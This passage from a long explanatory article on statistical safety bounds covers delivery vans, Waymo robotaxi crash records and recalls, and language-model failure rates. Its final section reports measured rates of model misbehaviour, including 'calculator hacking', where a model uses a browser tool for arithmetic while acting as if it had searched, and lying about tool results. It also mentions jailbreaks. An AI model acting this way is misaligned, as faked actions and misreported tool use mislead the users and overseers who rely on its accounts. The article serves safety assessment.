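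Critics can reply that a number may make a guess look like a measurement. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to give even one or two such probabilities and are very poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. This is a serious problem when the method requires confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, list personal bias among the sources of doubt an assessor should look for. They also say that calculating confidence from such doubts is very much a research topic.

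The conservative method protects against a badly chosen shape for the prior, but not against an overconfident *c*. An authority can limit the damage by having someone independent of the developer set *c* before testing, and by requiring enough tests to satisfy a more sceptical assessor. After 1,731 clean tests, assessors who started with 80% and 90% confidence would both accept the van's limit of 1 in 1,000, so they would not need to agree on which starting figure was right.

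## How is the bound revised as deployment data accumulates?

Once the vans are in service, every delivery adds to the evidence about their brakes. To update the bound, an assessor will examine this record repeatedly, but the zero-failure and Clopper-Pearson bounds are valid only for a number of demands chosen in advance.

A van that fails on 1.2 in 1,000 demands exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000. It has a 2.7% chance of completing 2,995 demands without a failure, so a single planned test would almost always reject it. If the maker restarts the count after each failure, the chance that at least one of ten runs reaches 2,995 is 1 − 0.973¹⁰, or about 24%. With no limit on the number of runs, the van is certain to pass eventually, after an average of about 30,000 demands, or 11 days of driving for the fleet.

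Even an assessor who counts every failure and recalculates the Clopper-Pearson bound each evening will eventually report a bound below the true failure rate. Each bound taken alone has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but the chance that at least one is too low grows with the number of recalculations and approaches 100%.

### Bounds that hold at every look

A 95% *confidence sequence* is a series of upper bounds on the failure rate, with at most a 5% chance that any of them ever falls below the true rate. The assessor can therefore check the bounds at any time and stop collecting data for any reason.

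One way to construct such a sequence is to treat the evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets, on every demand, that the failure rate is *p*/2 and not *p*. Each failure halves the stake. Each success multiplies it by (1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*), which is slightly more than 1. After *n* demands with *k* failures, the gambler has

*E* = (1/2)ᵏ × [(1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

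If the true failure rate is *p*, the rare halvings exactly balance the small gains and the average value of *E* stays at 1. If the true rate is higher, the gambler loses on average. Statisticians call such a quantity an *e-value*. Jean Ville proved an inequality in 1939 that implies, in both cases, that the chance of *E* ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. An assessor who sees *E* reach 20 can therefore reject *p*, and every higher rate, at 95% confidence.

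The upper bound at any moment is the *p* for which *E* equals 20. For low failure rates, it is about (5.99 + 1.39*k*)/*n*. The table applies this formula to the first 20,000 demands of a deployment, with both bounds in failures per 1,000 demands.

| Demands so far | Failures so far | Bound for a number fixed in advance | Bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
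| 8,000 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 12,000 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

With this bet, the van needs about 6,000 clean demands to meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, twice as many as a planned test needs. Between 8,000 and 12,000 demands, three more failures raise the bound from 0.92 to 0.96. The assessor may still quote 0.92, because all the bounds hold simultaneously, but only if the failure rate has not changed in the meantime.

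The gambler could instead bet everything on there being no failures. *E* would then reach 20 after 2,995 demands without a failure, as in the zero-failure test, but a single failure would permanently reduce it to zero. A maker who restarts the count after a failure gives the gambler a new stake after every loss and reports only the result of the last stake.

With a bet on half the rate, the bound settles at about 1.4 times the observed rate as failures accumulate. Dividing the initial stake among many different bets lets the bound keep approaching the observed rate, but usually makes it somewhat higher early on.

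### Letting the fleet grow in stages

A confidence sequence bounds the failure rate, but the maker also has to decide how many vans to put on the road next. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes bounding the probability of a mishap during the next period of operation, and letting the fleet operate only for as long as this probability stays acceptable. If the period passes without a mishap, the next one can be longer or involve more vehicles. The paper calls this "confidence bootstrapping".

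The calculation uses the worst-case prior from conservative Bayesian inference. Let *P* be the assessor's probability, before operation begins, that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. After *T* demands without one, the chance of completing another *kT* without one is at least the lowest value, over all failure rates *q*, of

[*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^(*T* + *kT*)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)^*T*].

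Suppose *P* is 0.9 and the system has completed 1,000 demands without a mishap. The failure rate that makes a mishap in the next 5,000 most likely is about 1 in 2,700. A system with that rate has a 69% chance of surviving the first 1,000 demands but only an 11% chance of surviving all 6,000. Even so, the guaranteed chance of no mishap in the next 5,000 is 94%. This figure depends on *k* but hardly at all on *T*, so each period without a mishap can justify a longer one.

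In one of their examples, a developer of self-driving cars is 80% confident, from simulation and track tests, that the accident rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre. The developer accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in each stage (the article prints 90%, evidently a slip). Over a short trial, a rate of 10⁻⁸ is practically zero, so the formula applies with *P* = 0.8 and gives *k* = 3. Each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month.

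| Month | Cars | Car-months completed without a mishap | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 onwards | 9 | 13 | 39, or 4.3 months |

In the first month, there is no mishap-free operation to count, so *T* is zero and the formula guarantees only an 80% chance of no mishap. The risk could therefore be 20%, twice the developer's 10% limit. That limit also applies to each stage separately rather than to the whole trial. Before the trial begins, the chance of a mishap at some point during it could be as high as 20%, the developer's full initial doubt.

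A growing fleet uses up the allowance quickly. In another of the examples, five vehicles for a controlled site such as a mine run for two years (120 vehicle-months) without a mishap. With *k* = 5, this justifies another 600 vehicle-months, enough to keep the five vehicles running for ten years. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use up the 600 in about ten months. Bishop and colleagues show that adding only three a month for the first year keeps the period covered above 15 months.

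As with any claim that software is free of faults, a single mishap reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong sign that a car does not meet a target of one accident per 100 million kilometres. It is not reasonable later, because a car that exactly meets the target still has about a 10% chance of an accident within 10 million kilometres, and a large fleet will have accidents. They therefore recommend the method only for the early deployment of ordinary cars, and for the whole life of simpler vehicles in controlled surroundings.

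### Koopman's objection

In the abstract of *SCSC Talk* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman says this kind of argument exposes road users to undue risk, whether it relies on accumulated miles or on the probability that the software is perfect. He objects to phased releases of software updates for the same reason. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that "safety testing" with no driver on board is unsafe and that bootstrapping doesn't fix this.

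The nine-car example shows why the objection is serious. If the developer's 80% confidence is misplaced, the developer finds out when a car has a mishap, and the person hurt may be a pedestrian who never agreed to a 10% risk.

Koopman instead proposes starting with a safety case, in which the developer argues from engineering evidence that the car is acceptably safe, and then using experience on the road to check that argument. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, argue that the decision to deploy should be based on testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. Developers can then treat near misses and mistaken assumptions as evidence against the car's safety before anyone is hurt.

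The strongest counterargument is that a safety case can also be wrong. Most of the early risk comes from the chance that its claim is false, as with a proof that rests on a doubtful world model. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini point out in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that a stronger claim held with the same confidence would hardly reduce this risk, but accident-free operation does. If an assessor is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and assumes no upper limit on the rate if that claim is false, the worst-case risk per demand starts at about 1 in 5. After 1,000 accident-free demands, it is below 1 in 10,000.

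This answers those who hope that a good enough safety case could make cautious deployment unnecessary, but it doesn't address the complaint that the public bears the risk of the first stages. The developer can reduce that risk by counting any violation of a safe distance as a mishap, as well as any crash, which the bootstrapping method allows. With a trained driver on board to take over, a 10% chance of such a violation is much easier to defend than a 10% chance of a crash. Under either approach, engineering evidence alone has to justify the first stage.

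### Carrying evidence across software updates

The calculations so far assume that the system never changes. Under He and colleagues' definition, an updated van has a new residual risk, so the engineers have to prove the bound again. IEC 61508 similarly accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. He and colleagues themselves complain that approving new systems is costly and holds back improvements to existing ones.

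Starting again after each update is practical for the van's brakes, because the fleet meets about 83,000 demands a month, but it is impractical for deaths. Even with 90% prior confidence that the death rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, supporting a limit of 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence takes 75.5 million miles without a death. The fleet drives about 50 million miles a year, so with monthly updates it would never reach that distance before the count restarted.

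Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, count the old version's record as evidence for the new version if the assessor can argue that the new version is no worse. They build on Zhao and colleagues, who put the failure rates before and after a change into one joint prior. The assessor states a confidence θ (here a probability, not the safety threshold) that each version meets a strict engineering goal, and a confidence φ that the new version fails no more often than the old. The method then finds the least favourable joint prior consistent with these confidences.

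With the same 90% confidence in each version and 95% confidence that the update did no harm, their formula gives these requirements for the same limit:

| Old version's miles without a death | Further miles needed with the new version |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 81 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87 million |

A good record for the old version can therefore remove the need for most of the new version's test driving, but a very long record makes the result worse. If the old version had a death rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a clean run of 7.55 billion miles would be slightly lucky. Under the least favourable prior, the run was clean because the old version was almost perfect. The assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a nearly perfect old version followed by a bad update, so the 5% doubt about the update dominates the result.

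The argument for improvement also has to be strong. If the assessor is only 80% confident that the update did no harm, below the 90% confidence in each version, the old record does not help. The new version then needs at least 87 million miles, more than if the assessor considered it alone.

Salako and colleagues describe several arguments that an update is no worse than the previous version. Engineers may have added an independent safety monitor that can only prevent failures, removed a known defect, or rebuilt the software with better methods. None of these arguments is certain. The assessor should base φ on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse, so a developer needs honest records of past updates, including the bad ones. The method also assumes that the two versions fail independently on their demands, at constant rates. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous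 for an assessor to try several forms of the argument and report the most favourable.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Robab Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and co-authors apply the same reasoning to a change of surroundings. Their vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%. They use this drop to justify 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. The vehicle has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. According to the paper, adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the guaranteed confidence in a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 from 84.4% to 89.9%.

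Those figures appear too high. A prior that meets every condition in the paper's theorem gives 82.7% without the winter record and 84.7% with it, so the guaranteed confidence cannot be higher than those values. The winter driving helps by only about two percentage points. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

A van's failure rate can also rise without an update, because the demands change. The assessor can watch for this by reversing the gambler's bet, so that the stake roughly doubles with each failure and shrinks slightly with each success. Whenever the stake falls below 1, the assessor resets it to 1, so that a long good record does not delay the alarm. If the alarm is set to sound at a stake of a million, false alarms will be at least a million demands apart on average, which is a year of driving for the fleet.

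An alarm based only on failures is slow to detect a rise in the failure rate. Evening deliveries made night demands four times as common and raised the van's failure rate to twice its limit. The alarm would take about 300,000 demands, or nearly four months, to sound, and the fleet would have about 64 failures in that time.

Watching the conditions is much faster. The same kind of bet on the share of night demands would detect the change after about 100 demands spread evenly over day and night. Since night falls on the whole fleet at once, engineers would have to compare whole days, but they would still notice the change within a few days. This works only for conditions that somebody recorded. If low sun became more common on the routes and nobody logged it, engineers could detect the change only from the failures.

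Checking each outcome by hand takes a lot of work, so some monitors rely partly on automatic judgements. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines many synthetic labels with a few true ones. The method computes lower bounds on the current risk that remain valid however often the data are checked, and it raises an alarm with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

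### When to withdraw a bound

An assessor should withdraw a bound as soon as one of its conditions is found to be false. Reasons for withdrawal include a system update with no argument that the earlier evidence still applies, operation outside the permitted domain, a drift alarm, or the discovery that the records have missed failures. Waiting for the failure count to confirm the problem could take months, as the night deliveries show.

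Sometimes the assessor can replace the bound with a higher one. Bishop and Povyakalo study how to do this in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, for cases where the mix of demands in use differs from the mix in the tests. If there were no failures, a safe correction is to multiply the bound by the largest factor by which any class of demand has become more common. For the evening deliveries that factor is four, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 4 in 10,000. The new bound no longer supports the van's limit, but it is still valid for the van if the failure rate within each class has stayed the same.

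To show that the van is unsafe, the assessor needs a lower confidence bound above the threshold; withdrawing the original bound is not enough. If the bound has been withdrawn but the van has not been shown to be unsafe, the evidence is inconclusive, and the maker will be tempted to keep driving until it becomes clear. An authority can avoid an argument at that stage by setting a rule in advance, for example that the fleet returns to the last size for which the evidence is still valid.

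### CENTRY and continual risk estimates

CENTRY, the framework in Banerjee and Raju's preprint, aims to automate much of this. It predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the discrepancies to infer risk ratings for the system's data, hardware and models. It then restricts whichever of these seems responsible, to keep the risk within a budget.

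Banerjee and Raju present formal guarantees that the system stays within its risk budget, over a limited period and in the long run. They also give results on how quickly CENTRY detects a problem, how often it raises false alarms, and when its ratings converge on the right values. Each result depends on its own stated assumptions.

The crucial assumption for a safety boundary concerns calibration. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, much as He and colleagues do, but CENTRY estimates hidden risk states from behaviour without observing the harm or its probability, and it does not need a true risk label at every step. Their preprint treats the division of risk among data, hardware and models as an approximation, and relies on a "risk-rating and calibration procedure" to allocate effects that arise from combinations of the three. Banerjee and Raju do not claim that behaviour alone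 can identify how much each contributes.

A rating within budget therefore limits actual harm only if somebody has shown that the ratings correspond to harm. For the van, this would mean comparing the ratings with recorded failures. CENTRY may help engineers find the cause of a problem sooner, but they would still need those records.

### Missing reports and deleted failures

Deployment records are usually less complete than test records, because nobody watches every delivery. The share of failures recorded can also change over time. If drivers and customers report 80% of failures in the first year and 40% in the second, the reported failure rate halves although the van is no safer, and a drift monitor would show an improvement.

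Comparing two separate sources can help estimate how many failures went unreported. Suppose the vans' own logs contain 40 failures and an insurer's files contain 30, of which 24 are also in the logs. The logs therefore contain 80% of the insurer's failures. If they also contain about 80% of all failures, the total is about 50. This estimate assumes that the two sources miss failures independently. Minor collisions that trigger no sensor and lead to no claim will be missing from both, which makes the true total higher.

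The records also need enough detail to remain useful after the software or operating conditions change. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording, for each decision, the software version, the sensor data needed to judge it later, and the conditions at the time. An assessor can then recalculate the bound for a new mix of conditions, or separate one version's failures from another's. They admit that such logging is not always practical, and their method does not account for mistakes in judging which decisions were wrong.

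Even complete records can mislead if the maker removes failures after repairing their causes. Suppose the fleet meets 10,000 demands and has five failures, the engineers repair the fault behind each one, and the last repair comes after 9,000 demands. The maker might argue that none of the five can happen again and claim 10,000 clean demands, for a bound of 0.3 in 1,000. There are two defensible ways to count:

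| How the assessor counts | Bound at 95% confidence, per 1,000 demands | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 demands and all five failures | 1.05 | No repair made the van worse |
| Only the 1,000 demands since the last repair | 3.0 | Nothing about the repairs |

Both figures are for a number of demands fixed in advance. The maker's figure is lower because it counts the demands from before the repairs but leaves out the failures that occurred on those demands. That would be legitimate only if the engineers could show that each repair worked and that the repaired van would have handled all the other demands just as well.

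For conventional software, engineers can sometimes show this by rerunning the recorded demands. This is harder to show for a system that learns from data, because retraining it to recognise one cyclist can change how it responds to everything else. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to such systems may make the failure rate fluctuate with no clear downward trend. In that case even the bound of 1.05 is unsafe, and the assessor has to use the 1,000 demands since the last repair.

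## What have driverless taxi records established so far?

Driverless taxis have now driven farther than any manufacturer could have in tests before release. Waymo, which has the largest fleet, reports on its safety data page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash.

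No other operator has a comparable public record. American companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Some older figures exist for Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared about a million driverless Waymo miles and 750,000 Cruise miles in San Francisco with human Uber driving. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' and Cruise's was significantly higher, so one operator's record is poor evidence of another's safety.

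### The main comparisons with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers wrote the largest peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's data page applies the same method to newer miles. The Waymo crashes come from the federal reports, and the human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. The researchers weight each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there. They also raise the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

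The taxi and human rates both count crashed vehicles per mile. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash only once in the human rate would make the taxis' crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims instead, in a partnership that Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes as non-paid. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) found in *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The sample was small, with nine property claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, according to Insurance-Canada.ca.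 Human drivers would have had about 25 injury claims over that distance. Based on these counts, Waymo's injury claim rate is at most about a quarter of the human rate, at 95% confidence.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, paid for the most independent of these studies, the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). IIHS researchers had earlier written guidelines for such comparisons with Waymo staff, and they too had to rely on Waymo's mileage figures. They read the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles from all companies, they kept the 22% for which the answer was yes or maybe. This left 64 Waymo crashes in 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human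 drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40).

### Which severity levels the data can settle

The crash counts follow from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided on Waymo's data page. The table adds the one-sided 95% Poisson bound for each count. All rates are per 100 million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Observed rate | Upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
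| Any reported injury | 183 | 67 | 76 | 377 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 29 | 36 | 161 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 21 |
| Death | 1 to 3 | 0.4 to 1.1 | 1.7 to 2.9 | 2.2 |

For the first three outcomes, the upper bound is less than a quarter of the human rate. The serious-injury count may be slightly low, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it has not obtained the police report. Even if three such cases were serious, the bound would be 4.4, about a fifth of the benchmark.

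Deaths are harder to assess because Waymo does not report them separately, saying that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. The "serious injury or death" category contains three crashes, so at most three of those were fatal. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes up to December 2024. The newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one in the federal records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car.

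The IIHS study's human rate of 2.2 comes from 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles. If Waymo's cars were in only one fatal crash, the bound is just below that rate, and a second would raise it to 2.3. The IIHS figure leaves out Atlanta and is not weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives, so such a small difference would be weak evidence either way.

The records are much further from establishing an absolute limit on deaths. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that has had one death needs about 1.2 billion miles in total to support that limit. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo (2026) reports, reaching that total would take over four more years without another death.

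### Being in a crash and causing one

All the crash counts above include crashes in which another driver was at fault. Waymo doesn't publish fault, which it calls a legal determination, but Teoh and colleagues judged it from the crash descriptions. The companies write these descriptions themselves, and nearly all contain redactions. The researchers considered the Waymo car the primary contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. Counting all ten, the upper bound on crashes caused by Waymo's cars is 0.34 per million miles, compared with 1.6 for all 64. The researchers did not judge fault in the 900,000 human crashes, so there is no comparable human rate. Insurance claims allow a closer comparison of fault because they concern liability.

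Nearly half of the 183 injury crashes on Waymo's page were front-to-rear collisions. These were 48% below the human benchmark, while injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below it. In the IIHS data, other drivers rear-ended a Waymo in 13 two-vehicle crashes, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle in 2. Waymos were hit from behind at a rate 40% lower than human drivers were, but the confidence interval includes zero difference. A car that is hit from behind may still be at fault if it braked for no good reason.

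Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records would not list that car as a crashed vehicle. This makes the comparison fairer, but a safety boundary based on the resulting rate would miss some harm the taxis cause, such as when one swerves and makes two other cars collide.

### What the average combines

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, arguing that researchers do the same for other safety technologies and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Recent versions account for a large share of those miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so Waymo drove over a third of its miles in the first half of 2026. The published figures imply no new crashes with serious injury or death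 from April to June 2026, in about 51 million miles. That quarter alone supports an upper bound of 5.9 such crashes per 100 million miles, well below the human rate of 21, although some police reports may be outstanding.

The crash record would be slow to reveal a bad update, however. If a new version had ten times the past rate of serious crashes, it would still have a 64% chance of driving its first 4 million miles without one. Any claim about the newest version therefore needs a separate argument that the update did not make the cars less safe.

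The same problem arises when Waymo enters a new city. For crashes with serious injury or death, again per 100 million miles, the local records give:

| City | Million miles | Crashes | Upper bound | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 5.1 | 10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 7.6 | 39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 4.5 | 15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 14 | 17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 35 | 22 |

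Atlanta's record has no serious crashes, but it is too short to show that Waymo avoids them better than human drivers there. It does show that Waymo is better at avoiding injuries in general. Austin's bound is below the benchmark when Austin is considered alone. For all five cities' bounds to hold together at 95% confidence, however, each must hold at 99%, which raises Austin's to 22, above the benchmark. A city as safe as Phoenix would need about 30 million miles without a serious crash before its own record could support the comparison with human drivers. None of the five cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven few miles on them.

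The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, the reduction is 90% by Waymo's method and 76% by the IIHS method. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.28. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS study averages over a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo weights its figure towards the streets it uses. A deliberately harsh comparison would set Waymo's own count of injury crashes, including minor ones, across all cities against the IIHS human rate of about 1.5 per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be about 55% lower.

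Neither study compares the taxis with a sober, attentive driver. Teoh and colleagues note that the human figures include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Britain's legal standard of a "careful and competent" driver is therefore harder to meet than these benchmarks, and Waymo says that nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The taxis also have an advantage in injury counts because they often travel empty, and 31 of the 64 were empty when they crashed. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall result, but it does not show how much of the injury reduction comes from empty seats.

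Finally, the record reflects both the software and the people who support it. In unusual situations, a Waymo car can ask a human agent for information. Waymo cites an independent audit that found this arrangement in line with industry practice. If the fleet grew faster than the staff and cars waited longer for answers, the crash rate could change even if the software did not. An assessor would therefore need to include staffing and response times in the stated conditions.

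### Faults that the crash rate did not reveal

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating reports that Waymo's taxis were driving past stopped school buses. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and formally recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December.

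A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Its recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the fault added nothing to the crash rate. Even if one violation in 100 injured a child, the 25 known violations would add an expected quarter of a crash to the 183.

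Driving into closed freeway lanes was a second repeated fault. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 taxis that might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). In November, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after further incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. It then issued another recall for the same problem and was still working on the remedy (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). That month's recalls covered all 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo reported no collisions from the closed lanes, but a comparison limited to surface streets would have excluded any such collisions.

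Fleet data could reveal such faults if the operator counted how often its cars met the relevant situations. If Waymo's cars met one stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, the fleet would have 400 encounters a week. Eight weeks without a violation would then support an upper limit on the violation rate of 1 in 1,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. Waymo's data page reports neither encounters nor violations, so outsiders cannot calculate the failure rate before or after the fix.

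### A comparison or a boundary?

The record proves a safety boundary for past driving if the reports are complete and the crashes were independent. On surface streets in five cities up to June 2026, Waymo's fleet averaged at most 2.9 crashes with serious injury or death per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence. This holds even if some versions were worse, because the Poisson bound applies to the average over all miles driven. Waymo updates its figures every few months, so an assessor who wants a bound that holds across all the updates should use about 3.7 instead.

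For the cars now on the road, the record supports a comparison with human drivers better than it supports an absolute safety boundary. The current version's serious-crash rate would have to be about seven times the 2.9 bound to match the human benchmark, which leaves a lot of room for errors in the benchmark and ordinary differences between versions. An absolute limit would leave similar room only if it were set well above the bound, and Waymo's page names no maximum acceptable rate. Waymo writes that these statistics are not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It makes its claim of reasonable safety in a safety case before each release, then checks that claim against the crash record.

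## Can failure rates be bounded for language models and agents?

An assessor can bound a chatbot's failure rate with the same arithmetic used for a van. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot, built on a language model, fails if it recommends a dangerous dose. If it answers 3 million independently sampled customer messages without a failure, its failure rate on such messages is at most one in a million, at 95% confidence. This test is easier to run than a road test because many copies of the model can answer at once and a bad answer in a test hurts nobody.

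Deployed language models need much lower limits on their failure rates because they handle so many queries. They process billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). At a failure rate of one in a million, a billion responses would contain about 1,000 failures. Supporting a limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

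The inputs are also harder to describe than traffic. People can type anything, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and they share the ones that work. A prompt that makes the chatbot fail half the time and appears in one message in 10 million adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the failure rate. If a popular forum post raises the prompt's frequency to one message in 10,000, the prompt adds 5 × 10⁻⁵, a thousand times as much, although the model has not changed.

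Finally, developers have to recognise the failures. A collision leaves physical evidence, but whether a reply is dangerous depends on its meaning, and people cannot read millions of replies. Developers therefore use another language model as a judge, and the judge's mistakes affect the bound.

### Forecasting failures from past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to forecast failure rates from past conversations. The researchers take a random sample of messages sent to the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and let the new model write the next reply. A language model grader checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or invented tool results. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the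 same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI described the work as a pilot. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before they had looked at the real rates.

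OpenAI's standard tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers compared these tests with the simulation on nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the standard tests. The researchers worked out the predictions in retrospect for all but the four cases that concern GPT-5.4. Three of the standard tests' six errors concern extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so gave no direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the standard tests in 16.

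The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones, but some were much further off. The table shows six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Kind of misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
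| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

In "calculator hacking", a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was 21 times too low.

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Over all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the simulation was not significantly better than this assumption. It was closer to the true rate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need a warning in those cases, but nobody knows in advance which cases they will be.

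To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. This removed any difference between old and new users, but the largest errors remained, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, for example in how the tools behaved. As with vehicles, the accuracy of the simulator therefore matters more than the number of runs. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

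Outside auditors have no access to private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### The smallest rate that the method can detect

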